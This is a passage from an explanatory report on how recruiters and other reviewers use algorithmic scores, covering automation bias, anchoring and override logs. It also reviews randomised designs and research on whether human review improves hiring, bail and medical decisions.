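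The study shows how people use advice when candidates are equally qualified. Following the software did not give anyone a less qualified shortlist, and it may be reasonable to let a recommendation break a tie. The software also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the study can't show whether people would accept obviously bad advice. The experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux is better evidence on that point, because wrong advice led more professionals to choose a clearly weaker candidate.

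Near-ties matter in real hiring because many applicants have scores close to the cutoff. A recruiter who follows biased software in these cases can defend each choice, since the person she picked was qualified. Over hundreds of choices, though, equally good applicants from one group will get fewer interviews.

The participants were members of the public rather than a sample of HR professionals. About 39 per cent reported a little experience in hiring or managing staff, and hiring experience had no clear effect on their choices. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15 per cent of the original rounds, so some were not paying much attention. Every participant had four minutes, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect was due to time pressure.

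Participants also took an implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. It measures how quickly people connect racial groups with words such as "competent". When participants took the test before choosing candidates, their preference for black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13 per cent higher than when they took it afterwards. For Asian candidates, the main change was that participants chose them less often for low-status jobs.

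The evidence for this benefit is weak. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but this was one of a dozen effects the researchers examined. None of the follow-up comparisons between particular groups was significant, and the test did not significantly change how closely people followed the software. If the benefit is real, the test may reduce stereotyping generally rather than automation bias.

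### Trust in the software

People may follow software partly because they believe that it is objective or has noticed something they missed, but sceptical reviewers can also accept wrong recommendations. The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated its accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94 per cent.

Participants who told Wilson and colleagues afterwards that the recommendations were poor had still followed them to some extent. For high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates when the software severely favoured the other group than when they had no advice.

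Among people who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias in line with stereotypes, such as favouring white candidates for high-status jobs, changed choices by only 4 per cent on average, while severe bias against stereotypes changed them by 49 per cent. These people may have been alert to the kind of discrimination they had heard about but not to an unfamiliar kind. The results are exploratory and come from small groups, since only 8 per cent of participants rated the recommendations as poor and 15 per cent called them unimportant.

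### Starting from the software's number

Someone who sees a number before making an estimate tends to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If Tarn's recruiter read Joan Pike's CV without a score, she might put Pike's chance of staying a year at 45 per cent. If she sees the software's score of 62 first, she might lower it to 55 and believe she has corrected the software, though she has moved less than halfway to the estimate she would have made without seeing the score.

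In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) studied how people adjust scores already on the screen. They showed 260 German speakers eight applicants for each of two jobs, AI project manager and software developer. Each applicant had a photo, a short career history and a score from 0 to 100 on a slider that participants could move. The software then presented two finalists.

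Half of the participants saw biased scores, in which applicants with Turkish names scored ten points lower than equally qualified applicants with German names and never became finalists. The other half saw nearly the same score for equally qualified applicants. Participants who saw the biased scores made more changes and were more often dissatisfied with the finalists. Overall, people tended to raise the Turkish applicants' scores and lower the German applicants', but the bias explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in how much people changed the scores.

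Afterwards, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked whether the software had favoured German applicants. Only 54 of the 130 people who had seen the biased scores said yes, so about 60 per cent missed the bias. Some of the 54 may have been guessing, because 15 of the 130 people who had seen unbiased scores also said yes.

People who changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. They may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without realising that the errors followed a pattern. Recruiters who review one applicant at a time could easily do the same. The pattern would be easier to see if Tarn put equally qualified applicants side by side or compared the average scores of different groups.

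Participants made smaller changes to the developers' scores than to the managers'. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that people knew less about the developer's job and therefore relied more on the score. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that made judgements without seeing a score, so it could not measure how strong the anchoring was. Most participants also had no experience in HR, and the career histories were very short.

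A reviewer's prejudices can affect which errors she corrects. The same paper describes an earlier study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who found that people were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative assessment of someone when that person belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They call this selective adherence, and they found no general automation bias. In the German experiment, people with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, although these feelings explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. If this also happens among recruiters, human review will be least effective for applicants from negatively stereotyped groups, who most need it.

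### Who is responsible for checking?

When software recommends applicants and a recruiter approves them, the recruiter may assume that the software has compared the applicants, while its developers may assume that the recruiter will catch any mistakes. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite earlier work on this "moral buffer", the way automated aids can weaken people's sense of responsibility for a decision.

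A second reviewer won't necessarily help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions. At Tarn, a hiring manager may likewise assume that the recruiter has checked a shortlist, when both of them are relying on the same score.

A personal sense of responsibility may matter more. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create this feeling by making some pilots more accountable, performance did not change significantly. The pilots who felt responsible may already have been more careful, so telling recruiters that they are accountable might not make them check more.

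Recruiters can also feel fully responsible and still check very little. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals about generative AI, which produces text such as job descriptions and interview summaries. Most felt they made the decisions themselves. One used an automated agent to screen CVs and said she could "almost blindly" pass along the 15 per cent of applicants it approved. She still felt in control, because she was responsible and the agent did what she told it to. Another saw no need to double-check the applicants her tool had filtered out.

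Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it often shapes the material recruiters use to make decisions. One recruiter had Google's Gemini transcribe a conversation with a hiring manager about a job and sort it into themes. The recruiter then used those themes in interview questions and scoring guides with little further work. Others had software summarise interviews and passed the summaries to the hiring manager. Software influenced what the recruiters asked and what they read about the answers, even though they could truthfully say that it didn't choose anyone.

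Some recruiters had little choice about using these tools. One described a company goal that required every department to use AI more, and others feared falling behind competitors or needed help with the growing number of applications. Some also distrusted applications that looked as if AI had written them, and relied on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks" instead. The same recruiter can therefore rely heavily on both software and intuition.

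Surati and colleagues' interviews show how an omission error can happen after a job interview. If a summary leaves out an applicant's best answer, the hiring manager can find it only in the transcript, and one recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read transcripts. The interviews can't show how often the software was wrong or whether better checking would have changed who got hired. They also can't show how common these habits are, because the researchers sought out people who used generative AI, and only a small share of the 560 they contacted on LinkedIn took part.

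## Does human review improve the result, and how can an employer check?

A person who reviews a system's output usually decides better than they would alone, but often worse than a good system would alone. Few employers can tell whether either is true of their own recruiters, because they don't record what the recruiter or the software would have decided without the other.

### Three standards

A reviewer and a system together may do better than the person alone, better than the system alone, or better than both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a study that used the same design and equally accurate software for different tasks. Two of them gave opposite results:

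| Task | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, a vendor could truthfully advertise that its software raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the customer would have got better results by letting the software decide. With the birds, people using the software did better than either people or the software alone.

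The right standard depends on what the employer is deciding. If Tarn Insurance is considering whether to buy software for its recruiters, it needs to know whether they make better decisions with the software than without it. If it already has the software and is deciding how freely recruiters may override it, it needs to compare their final decisions with the software's own. If a person must make the decision for legal or ethical reasons, it may be enough for the software to improve on what that person would decide alone.

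### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations (g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

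The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures, and themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison, because the other experiments didn't measure the AI alone. Those other results, more than nine in ten, therefore can't be used to tell whether the person added anything to the system.

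In the newer experiments, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This analysis was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the task may also have differed in other ways. But the result fits the earlier evidence that recruiters are better at collecting information than at combining it.

Most of these experiments were not about hiring, and their results vary widely. Still, they suggest that overrides will tend to make decisions worse when the score comes from a validated test, but could improve them when the score is an untested match percentage that is less accurate than the recruiter.

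*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether recruiters do better when they see a report from micro1's automated interviewer. Two of the authors work at micro1. In the experiment, 1,108 applicants for four junior technical jobs completed the automated interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw only the CV and a CV score, or to one who also saw the interview report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them.

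Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46 per cent passed, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The estimated difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large. The experiment had no group in which the software alone drew up the shortlist, so it can't show whether the recruiters improved on the report. Aka and colleagues also didn't observe how well anyone did the job afterwards.

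### Recruiters and recommendations at Jobindex

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares recruiters alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together in daily use, but only on gender balance. The study is set at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The search results hide candidates' names, photos and gender.

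The data cover 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. For each arrangement, Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of women in the database who were chosen and divided it by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.70 means a woman was 30 per cent less likely to be chosen than a man.

| Who chose the candidates | Parity ratio |
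|---|---|
| The software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters, from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching by hand, having skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters searching by hand after looking at the list | 0.88 |
| Recruiters using the list and their own searches together | 0.85 |

For the software's row, Kaya and Bogers took as many names from the top of each list as the recruiter contacted. On this measure, recruiters using the software did better than recruiters alone or the software alone. The group they chose from the list was more balanced than the software's top recommendations, and their later searches were even more balanced.

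The comparison between using and skipping the list is weak, however, because recruiters decided for each job whether to look at it. They often based this on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, both of which could affect how many suitable women there were. The software's own recommendations were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters used the list (0.71) than for all jobs (0.70), so the jobs differed a little before any recruiter got involved. The ratio for later searches might also be high partly because recruiters had already taken the most obvious men from the list, which would have changed the mix their own searches turned up.

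The ratios also compare against everyone in the database rather than only people qualified for the job. A portal with many vacancies for electricians would have a ratio below 1 even if its recruiters treated every electrician alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same job category, men were more likely to be contacted in about 85 per cent of categories.

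Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so nobody can say whether the more balanced lists contained better or worse candidates. The nearest measure is whether candidates replied that they were interested in the job, which doesn't show whether they would be good at it. About 15 per cent said they were interested, and the rate was very slightly higher for jobs with more balanced lists.

### Two scores for the same applicant

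In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) measured how much a particular score affects expert reviewers. They ran the experiment with a highly selective American university that received 19,545 applications in one admissions round. They built two models to predict admission, one trained on the previous year's decisions and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73 per cent of applicants.

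Admissions officers saw one of the two scores for each applicant, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it didn't grow consistently when the two scores were further apart.

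The result rules out a large effect but not a meaningful one. The true difference could be as much as about 1 percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

Lee and colleagues point out two possible explanations for this result. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have considered it but treated a gap of a point or two as unimportant, which would be sensible given how much equally good models disagree. The higher admission rate among applicants with higher scores doesn't show which explanation is right. The models had learned from past admissions decisions, so the officers' choices would match the scores even if nobody looked at them.

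It may also be wrong to assume that the score an officer sees should ideally have no effect on her decision. She sees only one score and can't know that another model disagrees. If the score tells her something new about an applicant, a higher one should make her slightly more favourable. It should make no difference only if she has already learned everything in it from the application, which is possible here because the officers read the essays and school records that the models used, as well as recommendation letters that the models didn't have.

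The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, not as a recommendation. The officers were also experienced and had no cutoff to apply. These differences may explain why they reacted so differently from the members of the public who had four minutes to choose among five CVs and largely copied the software's bias. A similar result at another employer wouldn't show that its recruiters are exercising good judgement. If they are ignoring the score, they are protecting applicants from its errors, but the employer is paying for software that changes nothing. To find out whether recruiters are using the score well, the employer would need a third group of applications with no score and some measure of whether the decisions were good.

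### Keeping an override log

An employer can check its own reviewers if it records the right things before the outcomes are known. At Tarn, the log would need an entry for every case in the test, including those in which the recruiter agreed with the software, since overrides mean little without something to compare them with. Each entry should contain:

- the recruiter's own estimate, made before she sees the score
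- the score and the version of the software that produced it
- her final estimate and decision
- her main reason for any override, chosen from a short list, with the fact behind it and how she checked it
- the outcome, added later by someone who doesn't know what the score was or whether she overrode it.

Employers are most likely to leave out the recruiter's estimate from before seeing the score. Recording it lets Tarn apply all three standards to the same people. If the Brier score (where lower is better) turns out to be 0.24 for recruiters' first estimates, 0.21 for the software and 0.22 for recruiters' final estimates, then recruiters predicted outcomes better with the software than without it, but not as well as the software alone. Recording first estimates takes time, so Tarn could do it for a random one in five applications.

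If staff choose their reason for each override from a fixed list, an employer can count the reasons and test each one separately, as Schechtman and colleagues did with the college advisers' logged actions. Tarn's list might include a missing fact, an error in the data, a job unlike those in the training data and a general impression. If overrides based on checked facts turn out well and those based on impressions don't, Tarn can discourage impression-based overrides.

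Trade publications recommend similar records to help employers explain their decisions. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* advises employers to document everything from the design of an assessment to exceptions, overrides and the final decision. Such a record can show that a recruiter had a reason for her decision, but employers need data on outcomes to judge whether her reasons are good.

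### The people nobody hired

Even a complete log has gaps, because of selective labels: Tarn learns how people turn out only if it hires them.

| | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | Outcome known | Override, outcome unknown |
| Not recommended | Override, outcome known | Outcome unknown |

Suppose a recruiter rejects 30 recommended applicants and hires ten others, eight of whom stay a year. Her log shows a retention rate of 80 per cent, but the rate would be the same whether five or 25 of the rejected applicants would have stayed. A recruiter can therefore look good on this measure while turning away many applicants who would have stayed.

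Tarn can fill part of the gap cheaply by interviewing a random 20 of the recommended applicants whom recruiters wanted to drop. At £100 an interview, this would cost £2,000. The interviewers shouldn't know which applicants these are. An interview result is a poorer measure than a year at work, but it is better than no information about the people recruiters reject.

A more complete solution is to withhold the score from the reviewer in some cases, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that an analyst can then work out how much the score changes the error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

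Suppose Tarn randomly splits 800 applicants into two equal groups, and recruiters see scores for only one group. Let S be the unknown number of applicants in each group who would stay if hired. Because the split is random, S should be about the same in both groups.

| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and stayed | 22 | 27 |
| Hired and left (error) | 18 | 13 |
| Rejected but would have stayed (error) | S − 22 | S − 27 |
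| Total errors | S − 4 | S − 14 |

Subtracting one total from the other cancels S, so showing the scores led to ten fewer errors per 400 applicants whatever the value of S. The same method works if one kind of error is more serious than the other.

The score must affect the outcome only through the hiring decision, not, for example, through better training for high scorers. Applicants also compete for the same job, so a recruiter who sees scores for half of them may favour or neglect that half. Tarn could instead show or hide the scores for a whole vacancy at a time, or have two recruiters draw up separate shortlists, as in the micro1 experiment.

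This design shows whether the software helps the recruiter. It can't show exactly how well the software would do alone, because the software might have hired people whom the recruiters rejected in both groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues can only calculate a range for that comparison, although the range is sometimes narrow enough to give an answer.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk assessment recommends either releasing an arrested person without payment or requiring cash bail. Judges who didn't see the recommendation departed from it in 30 per cent of cases, and those who did see it departed from it in 24 per cent. The recommendation therefore influenced some decisions, but judges made about as many errors with it as without it. Human review did improve on the system alone. Always following the recommendation would have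 produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes than the judges made, mainly because the recommendation was too harsh.

### How many overrides are enough?

Suppose Tarn's recruiters hire 60 people against the software's recommendation, and 33 of them (55 per cent) stay a year. Of 60 people hired for the same jobs on the software's recommendation, 39 (65 per cent) stay a year. The overrides seem to have reduced retention by 10 percentage points.

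1. The standard error of the difference is √(0.55 × 0.45/60 + 0.65 × 0.35/60) = 0.089.
2. The margin of error is 1.96 × 0.089 = 0.17, or about 17 points either way.
3. The true difference could therefore be anything from 27 points worse to 7 points better.

Tarn can't tell from this log whether its recruiters are making hiring worse. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, Tarn would need about 370 people in each group. At five such hires a month, that would take over six years, and the software would probably have changed several times by then.

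A smaller employer can pool the records of all its recruiters, or use an earlier outcome, such as whether new hires are still employed after 90 days. It can also ask the vendor to combine logs from several customers. If none of this is possible, it will have to rely on published research and on the quality of the reasons in the log.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of cases. Suppose the 60 people hired against advice had an average score of 0.40, and the scores are well calibrated. About 24 of them would be expected to stay, but 33 did. That is more than chance would usually produce, so the recruiters apparently had useful information that the scores missed. But if 65 per cent of the recommended people they passed over would have stayed, compared with 55 per cent of the people they hired instead, Tarn would still have done better without the overrides.

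The 65 per cent is uncertain because it comes only from recommended candidates whom Tarn hired. If recruiters passed over recommended candidates who interviewed badly, those people might have stayed less often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of 15 firms had a similar limitation.

### Some reviewers may be worth trusting

An average can also hide large differences between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in an American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial, with advice from an algorithm. A judge who releases very few defendants will see few missed court dates or new crimes, even if her judgement is poor. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants.

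On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10 per cent who did better than the algorithm were no more experienced than their colleagues, so Tarn can't assume that its senior recruiters are the best at deciding when to override a score.

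Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seemed to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A recruiter who has just seen a hire go badly wrong might react the same way.

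Angelova and colleagues also faced the problem of selective labels, since nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done. They relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random. The most lenient judges release a large share of defendants, and what those defendants go on to do helps to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released the people they detained. This would be harder in hiring, where even the most generous recruiter rejects most applicants. But Tarn can copy the simpler part of the method by assigning applications to recruiters at random and comparing each recruiter's hires with the same number of hires from the top of the software's list. It will need a lot of data on each recruiter before it gives some of them more freedom than others.

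### Does the reviewer know something the score doesn't?

Reviewers can have useful information and still make worse decisions than the system because they use it badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduced the swapping test that Schechtman and colleagues later applied to college advisers. If an expert knows nothing beyond the system's data, swapping the expert's decisions in two cases with identical data should improve the results as often as it worsens them.

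Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decide whether to admit such patients, and a standard risk score uses nine facts about each one. Suppose two patients had the same nine facts, but doctors admitted one and sent the other home. If only the admitted patient turned out to need hospital treatment, swapping the decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. For most pairs, swapping doesn't change the number of errors, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

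Swapping the doctors' decisions within 1,000 identical pairs of patients made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in two. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the doctors must have been using information that the score lacks. Yet they were right about only 55 per cent of patients, while the score was right about 79 per cent at its most accurate cutoff. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who were being cautious. They admitted 99 per cent of the patients who needed it, and that cutoff would have admitted only 73 per cent. But even a cautious cutoff that would have admitted 98 per cent of them was right slightly more often than the doctors.

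Tarn could run the same test on interviewers' ratings. It would pair employees who had the same score and the same answers on the application form but different interview ratings, and keep the pairs in which one person stayed and the other left. If the ratings don't help predict who stays, the higher-rated person should have stayed in about half of these pairs. Chance alone would produce 33 or more of 50 pairs less than 2 per cent of the time.

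Exact matches are rare when a system uses many facts. In a later paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found that 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 groups with identical facts, most with only a handful of people. Testing each group separately would also mislead, because about 33 of the 669 tests would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if the experts added nothing. A simpler check is to group people by their score alone and see whether the expert's decision still predicts the outcome within each group. The doctors' decisions did so for most values of the risk score. This shows that the doctors added information missing from that particular score, but a better model using the same facts might capture it too.

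Both tests need outcomes for everyone in the comparison. Hospitals could see whether patients they had sent home came back, but Tarn could run the tests only on people it hired. Resignation forecasts avoid this problem, as long as managers record their predictions before acting on them.

If the ratings contain extra information, Tarn may do better to add them to the formula, with a weight based on past outcomes, than to allow more overrides. If a test with many pairs finds none, Tarn has good reason to restrict overrides that are based on general impressions.

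## What helps HR staff read scores better?

An employer can try to help recruiters read scores better by training them, changing what the screen shows, or having them make their own judgement before they see the score. Researchers have tested versions of all three. Most versions changed people's behaviour or opinions, but few led to better decisions. Many of the participants were students or online workers rather than HR staff.

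### What HR staff know

*HR Professionals' Beliefs about Effective Human Resource Practices* (Rynes, Colbert and Brown, 2002) asked 5,000 HR professionals whether they agreed with various research findings. The 959 who replied trusted intelligence and personality tests much less than the research of the time supported. More than 15 years later, *Selection Myths* (Fisher, Risavy and colleagues) retested eight of the survey's false statements about selection on 453 HR practitioners in the US and Canada. The newer group did significantly worse than the 2002 group on four of the eight and better on two.

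Only 24.6 per cent of the newer group correctly rejected the claim that the most valid interviews are designed around each applicant's unique background. Interviews that ask everyone the same planned questions predict job performance much better. And 22.3 per cent thought a handwriting expert could help predict job performance.

These results may understate how much HR staff know. Every statement was false, so anyone who expected a mix of true and false ones would have agreed too often. Four of the ten statements were about intelligence, and the estimated validity of ability tests has since fallen from 0.51 to 0.31, so doubting such tests now looks more reasonable.

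Fisher and colleagues asked what percentage of the variance in job performance employers can predict when they hire someone. The average answer was 59.6 per cent, which corresponds to a validity of about 0.77. Tarn Insurance's test has a validity of 0.3, so Joan Pike's score meant she had about a 62 per cent chance of performing above average. A recruiter who believed the test had a validity of 0.77 would put that chance at 89 per cent.

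Neither years in HR nor level of education predicted how many false statements practitioners recognised, and those with an HR certification did no better than those without one. In 2002, holders of a senior certification agreed with the research somewhat more often. Fisher and colleagues grouped all certifications together, so they could have missed differences in how well each one teaches the subject.

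A British study suggests that the type of training matters. *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations* (Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, 2021), a review of 21 papers, describes the study, in which 193 practitioners and 283 laypeople estimated the validity of 13 assessment methods. Occupational psychologists made the most accurate estimates. Practitioners with HR degrees or professional HR qualifications did not differ significantly from laypeople in accuracy.

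### Reading a dashboard

HR staff can know the research and still not understand the screen in front of them. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard, based on a real recruiting product, that ranked applicants and gave each a grade and a skill match. The top applicant had an A but a much lower skill match than the applicants ranked below, and nothing on the screen explained why.

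The managers answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements, such as "The data foundation is known". Average scores were between two and three out of five, compared with about 1.7 for guessing. Many managers therefore misread the screen or thought it contained more information than it did.

Managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as high averaged 2.0 to 2.5 correct answers, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 for those who rated it as low. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that the first group may have been overconfident. To find out who needs training, an employer should therefore test its staff on its own dashboard instead of asking how confident they feel.

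### Warnings and responsibility

The simplest remedy is to tell recruiters that the software makes mistakes. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested this in *Check the box!* (2023) with 93 people, mostly psychology students. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister".

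One group got only basic instructions. Another also got a warning that similar systems had made errors, and an instruction to check all relevant information. A third learned that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards. Within each group, half the participants saw one matching score per applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

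| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Suitable applicants chosen, first job | Suitable applicants chosen, second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 of 5 | 4.46 of 5 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 of 5 | 4.39 of 5 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 of 5 | 4.19 of 5 |

By some measures, the warning made people check more, but it did not significantly improve their choices. People who received the warning also rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did. Telling people they were responsible made them feel more responsible but did not significantly change how much they checked.

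One reason may be that people looked in the wrong place. For the second job, the warned group spent significantly more time only on transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations, but the planted errors were visible on the profile pages. A more specific warning, such as "compare the essential requirements with the CV", might work better, though the experiment didn't test one.

Kupfer and colleagues' results don't support their recommendation to improve decisions by warning people about errors and showing them less condensed data. People who saw three ratings spent longer on the first screen than those who saw one score, but they chose about as many suitable applicants. People who opened more detail pages chose better, but they may simply have been more careful. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because it was small and even the group with basic instructions chose more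 than four of the five suitable applicants.

### Teaching people to use a rule

A short lesson can persuade people to rely more on a formula. In *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022) asked 171 people, mostly students, to predict the first-year grades of 20 real psychology students, and those of 20 more a month later. For each student, participants saw a school grade, an admission test score, a personal statement and the prediction of a formula based on the grade and test score. The formula's validity was about 0.5. Personal statements predict grades very poorly.

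Some participants first watched a ten-minute video explaining that formulas make mistakes but still predict better than people do, why this is so, and why adjusting a formula's answers usually makes them worse. Straight after the video, their predictions were 0.72 standard deviations closer to the formula's than those of participants who hadn't watched it, and more accurate. A month later they still followed the formula more closely, by 0.44 standard deviations, but were no longer clearly more accurate. The gap narrowed mainly because the other participants had moved closer to the formula.

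People who had watched the video would still have done better by copying the formula every time. The correlation between their predictions and the real grades was 0.16 lower than the formula's, or 0.10 lower if they could also earn money for accuracy. For people who hadn't watched the video, it was 0.19 lower. Paying people for accuracy slightly increased use of the formula in this experiment but led to fewer correct predictions in an earlier one, so it is not a dependable remedy.

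Recruiters may also resist a formula because it leaves them with less control. In one of the experiments that Neumann and colleagues review, 142 American workers imagined choosing someone to take over their old job. They were more willing to use a formula if they could set its weights than if the organisation had set them. Letting them choose the interview questions made no difference. The experiment measured only what people said they would do. But formulas with equal weights predict well, so Tarn would probably lose little accuracy by letting its recruiters agree on sensible weights, as long as they applied them to every candidate.

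Letting people make small adjustments may work as a transitional step. The review describes an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who were allowed to adjust a model's forecasts in a first round were more likely to accept forecasts they couldn't adjust in a second.

Training cannot remove every reason for resistance. The same review describes experiments in which people gave HR managers less credit for the results when the managers used structured interviews and let a computer combine the information. Practitioners who expected this saw it as a threat to their professional status and were less willing to use such methods. Tarn could reduce the problem by judging its recruiters on how well they design interviews and collect evidence, rather than on how often they identify an exceptional candidate.

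### One score shown three ways

Tarn could present Pike's test result in several ways without changing the information behind it:

| Format | What the recruiter sees |
|---|---|
| Percentile and validity | 84th percentile on a test with a validity of 0.3 |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 applicants with this score, about 62 would perform above average and 38 below |
| Expectancy chart | Share performing above average in each fifth of scores, from lowest to highest: 33, 43, 50, 57 and 67 per cent. Pike is in the highest fifth |

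A natural frequency is a count of people out of a stated total. It shows the 38 likely disappointments, while "84th percentile" is easy to misread as an 84 per cent chance of success. An expectancy chart shows how much the chance of success changes between low and high scores, but it is less precise about Pike because the highest fifth includes people who scored well above her.

Plain-language effect sizes can mislead as well as help. A common one, the binomial effect size display, adds half the correlation to 50 per cent for high scorers and subtracts it for low scorers. For a validity of 0.3, it gives success rates of 65 and 35 per cent. But if Tarn divided its applicants into those above and below average on the test, about 60 per cent of the higher group and 40 per cent of the lower group would perform above average, so the display would exaggerate the test's value.

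Experiments have mostly tested whether these formats persuade people to use structured interviews, not whether they help anyone read an applicant's score. The results that Neumann and colleagues review are modest. Laypeople found icon arrays, which draw one small figure for each person, slightly more useful than tables. Among 156 people whose jobs involved managing or recruiting, graphs helped only those who were already good at reading them. In another experiment, alternative effect sizes made students feel they understood validity better, but didn't do so for 144 hiring managers.

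Giving people something to compare a number with worked better. In an experiment with 201 HR professionals, the unstructured interview was slightly more popular than the structured one among those who saw only one of them and its validity. The structured interview was more popular among those who saw both side by side, and among those who saw one alongside the range of validities of other common methods. A vendor's "0.3" will therefore mean more to Tarn's recruiters if it appears next to the validities of structured interviews (0.42) and unstructured ones (0.19).

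### Showing confidence

Software can also display how sure it is, so that reviewers know which cases to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) included a version of this in an experiment with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. They had advice from simulated software that identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some saw the advice with an explanation. Others also saw the software's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain, but they did not do significantly better.

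A displayed confidence level can do harm if it is wrong. Suppose that, in Dell'Acqua's model of a recruiter's effort, a right decision is worth 1, or 0.75 after subtracting the effort of checking. If the screen shows that a recommendation is 80 per cent likely to be right, the recruiter will accept it unchecked, because 0.8 is more than 0.75. But Tarn's call-centre software was overconfident, and only 60 per cent of the people it scored at 0.8 stayed. Accepting the recommendation is then worth only 0.6, so she should have checked it. If the software were underconfident, she would waste time checking good recommendations.

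This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and real recruiters may pay less attention to the percentage. Still, an employer should check that the displayed confidence is well calibrated before telling staff to use it to decide where to look.

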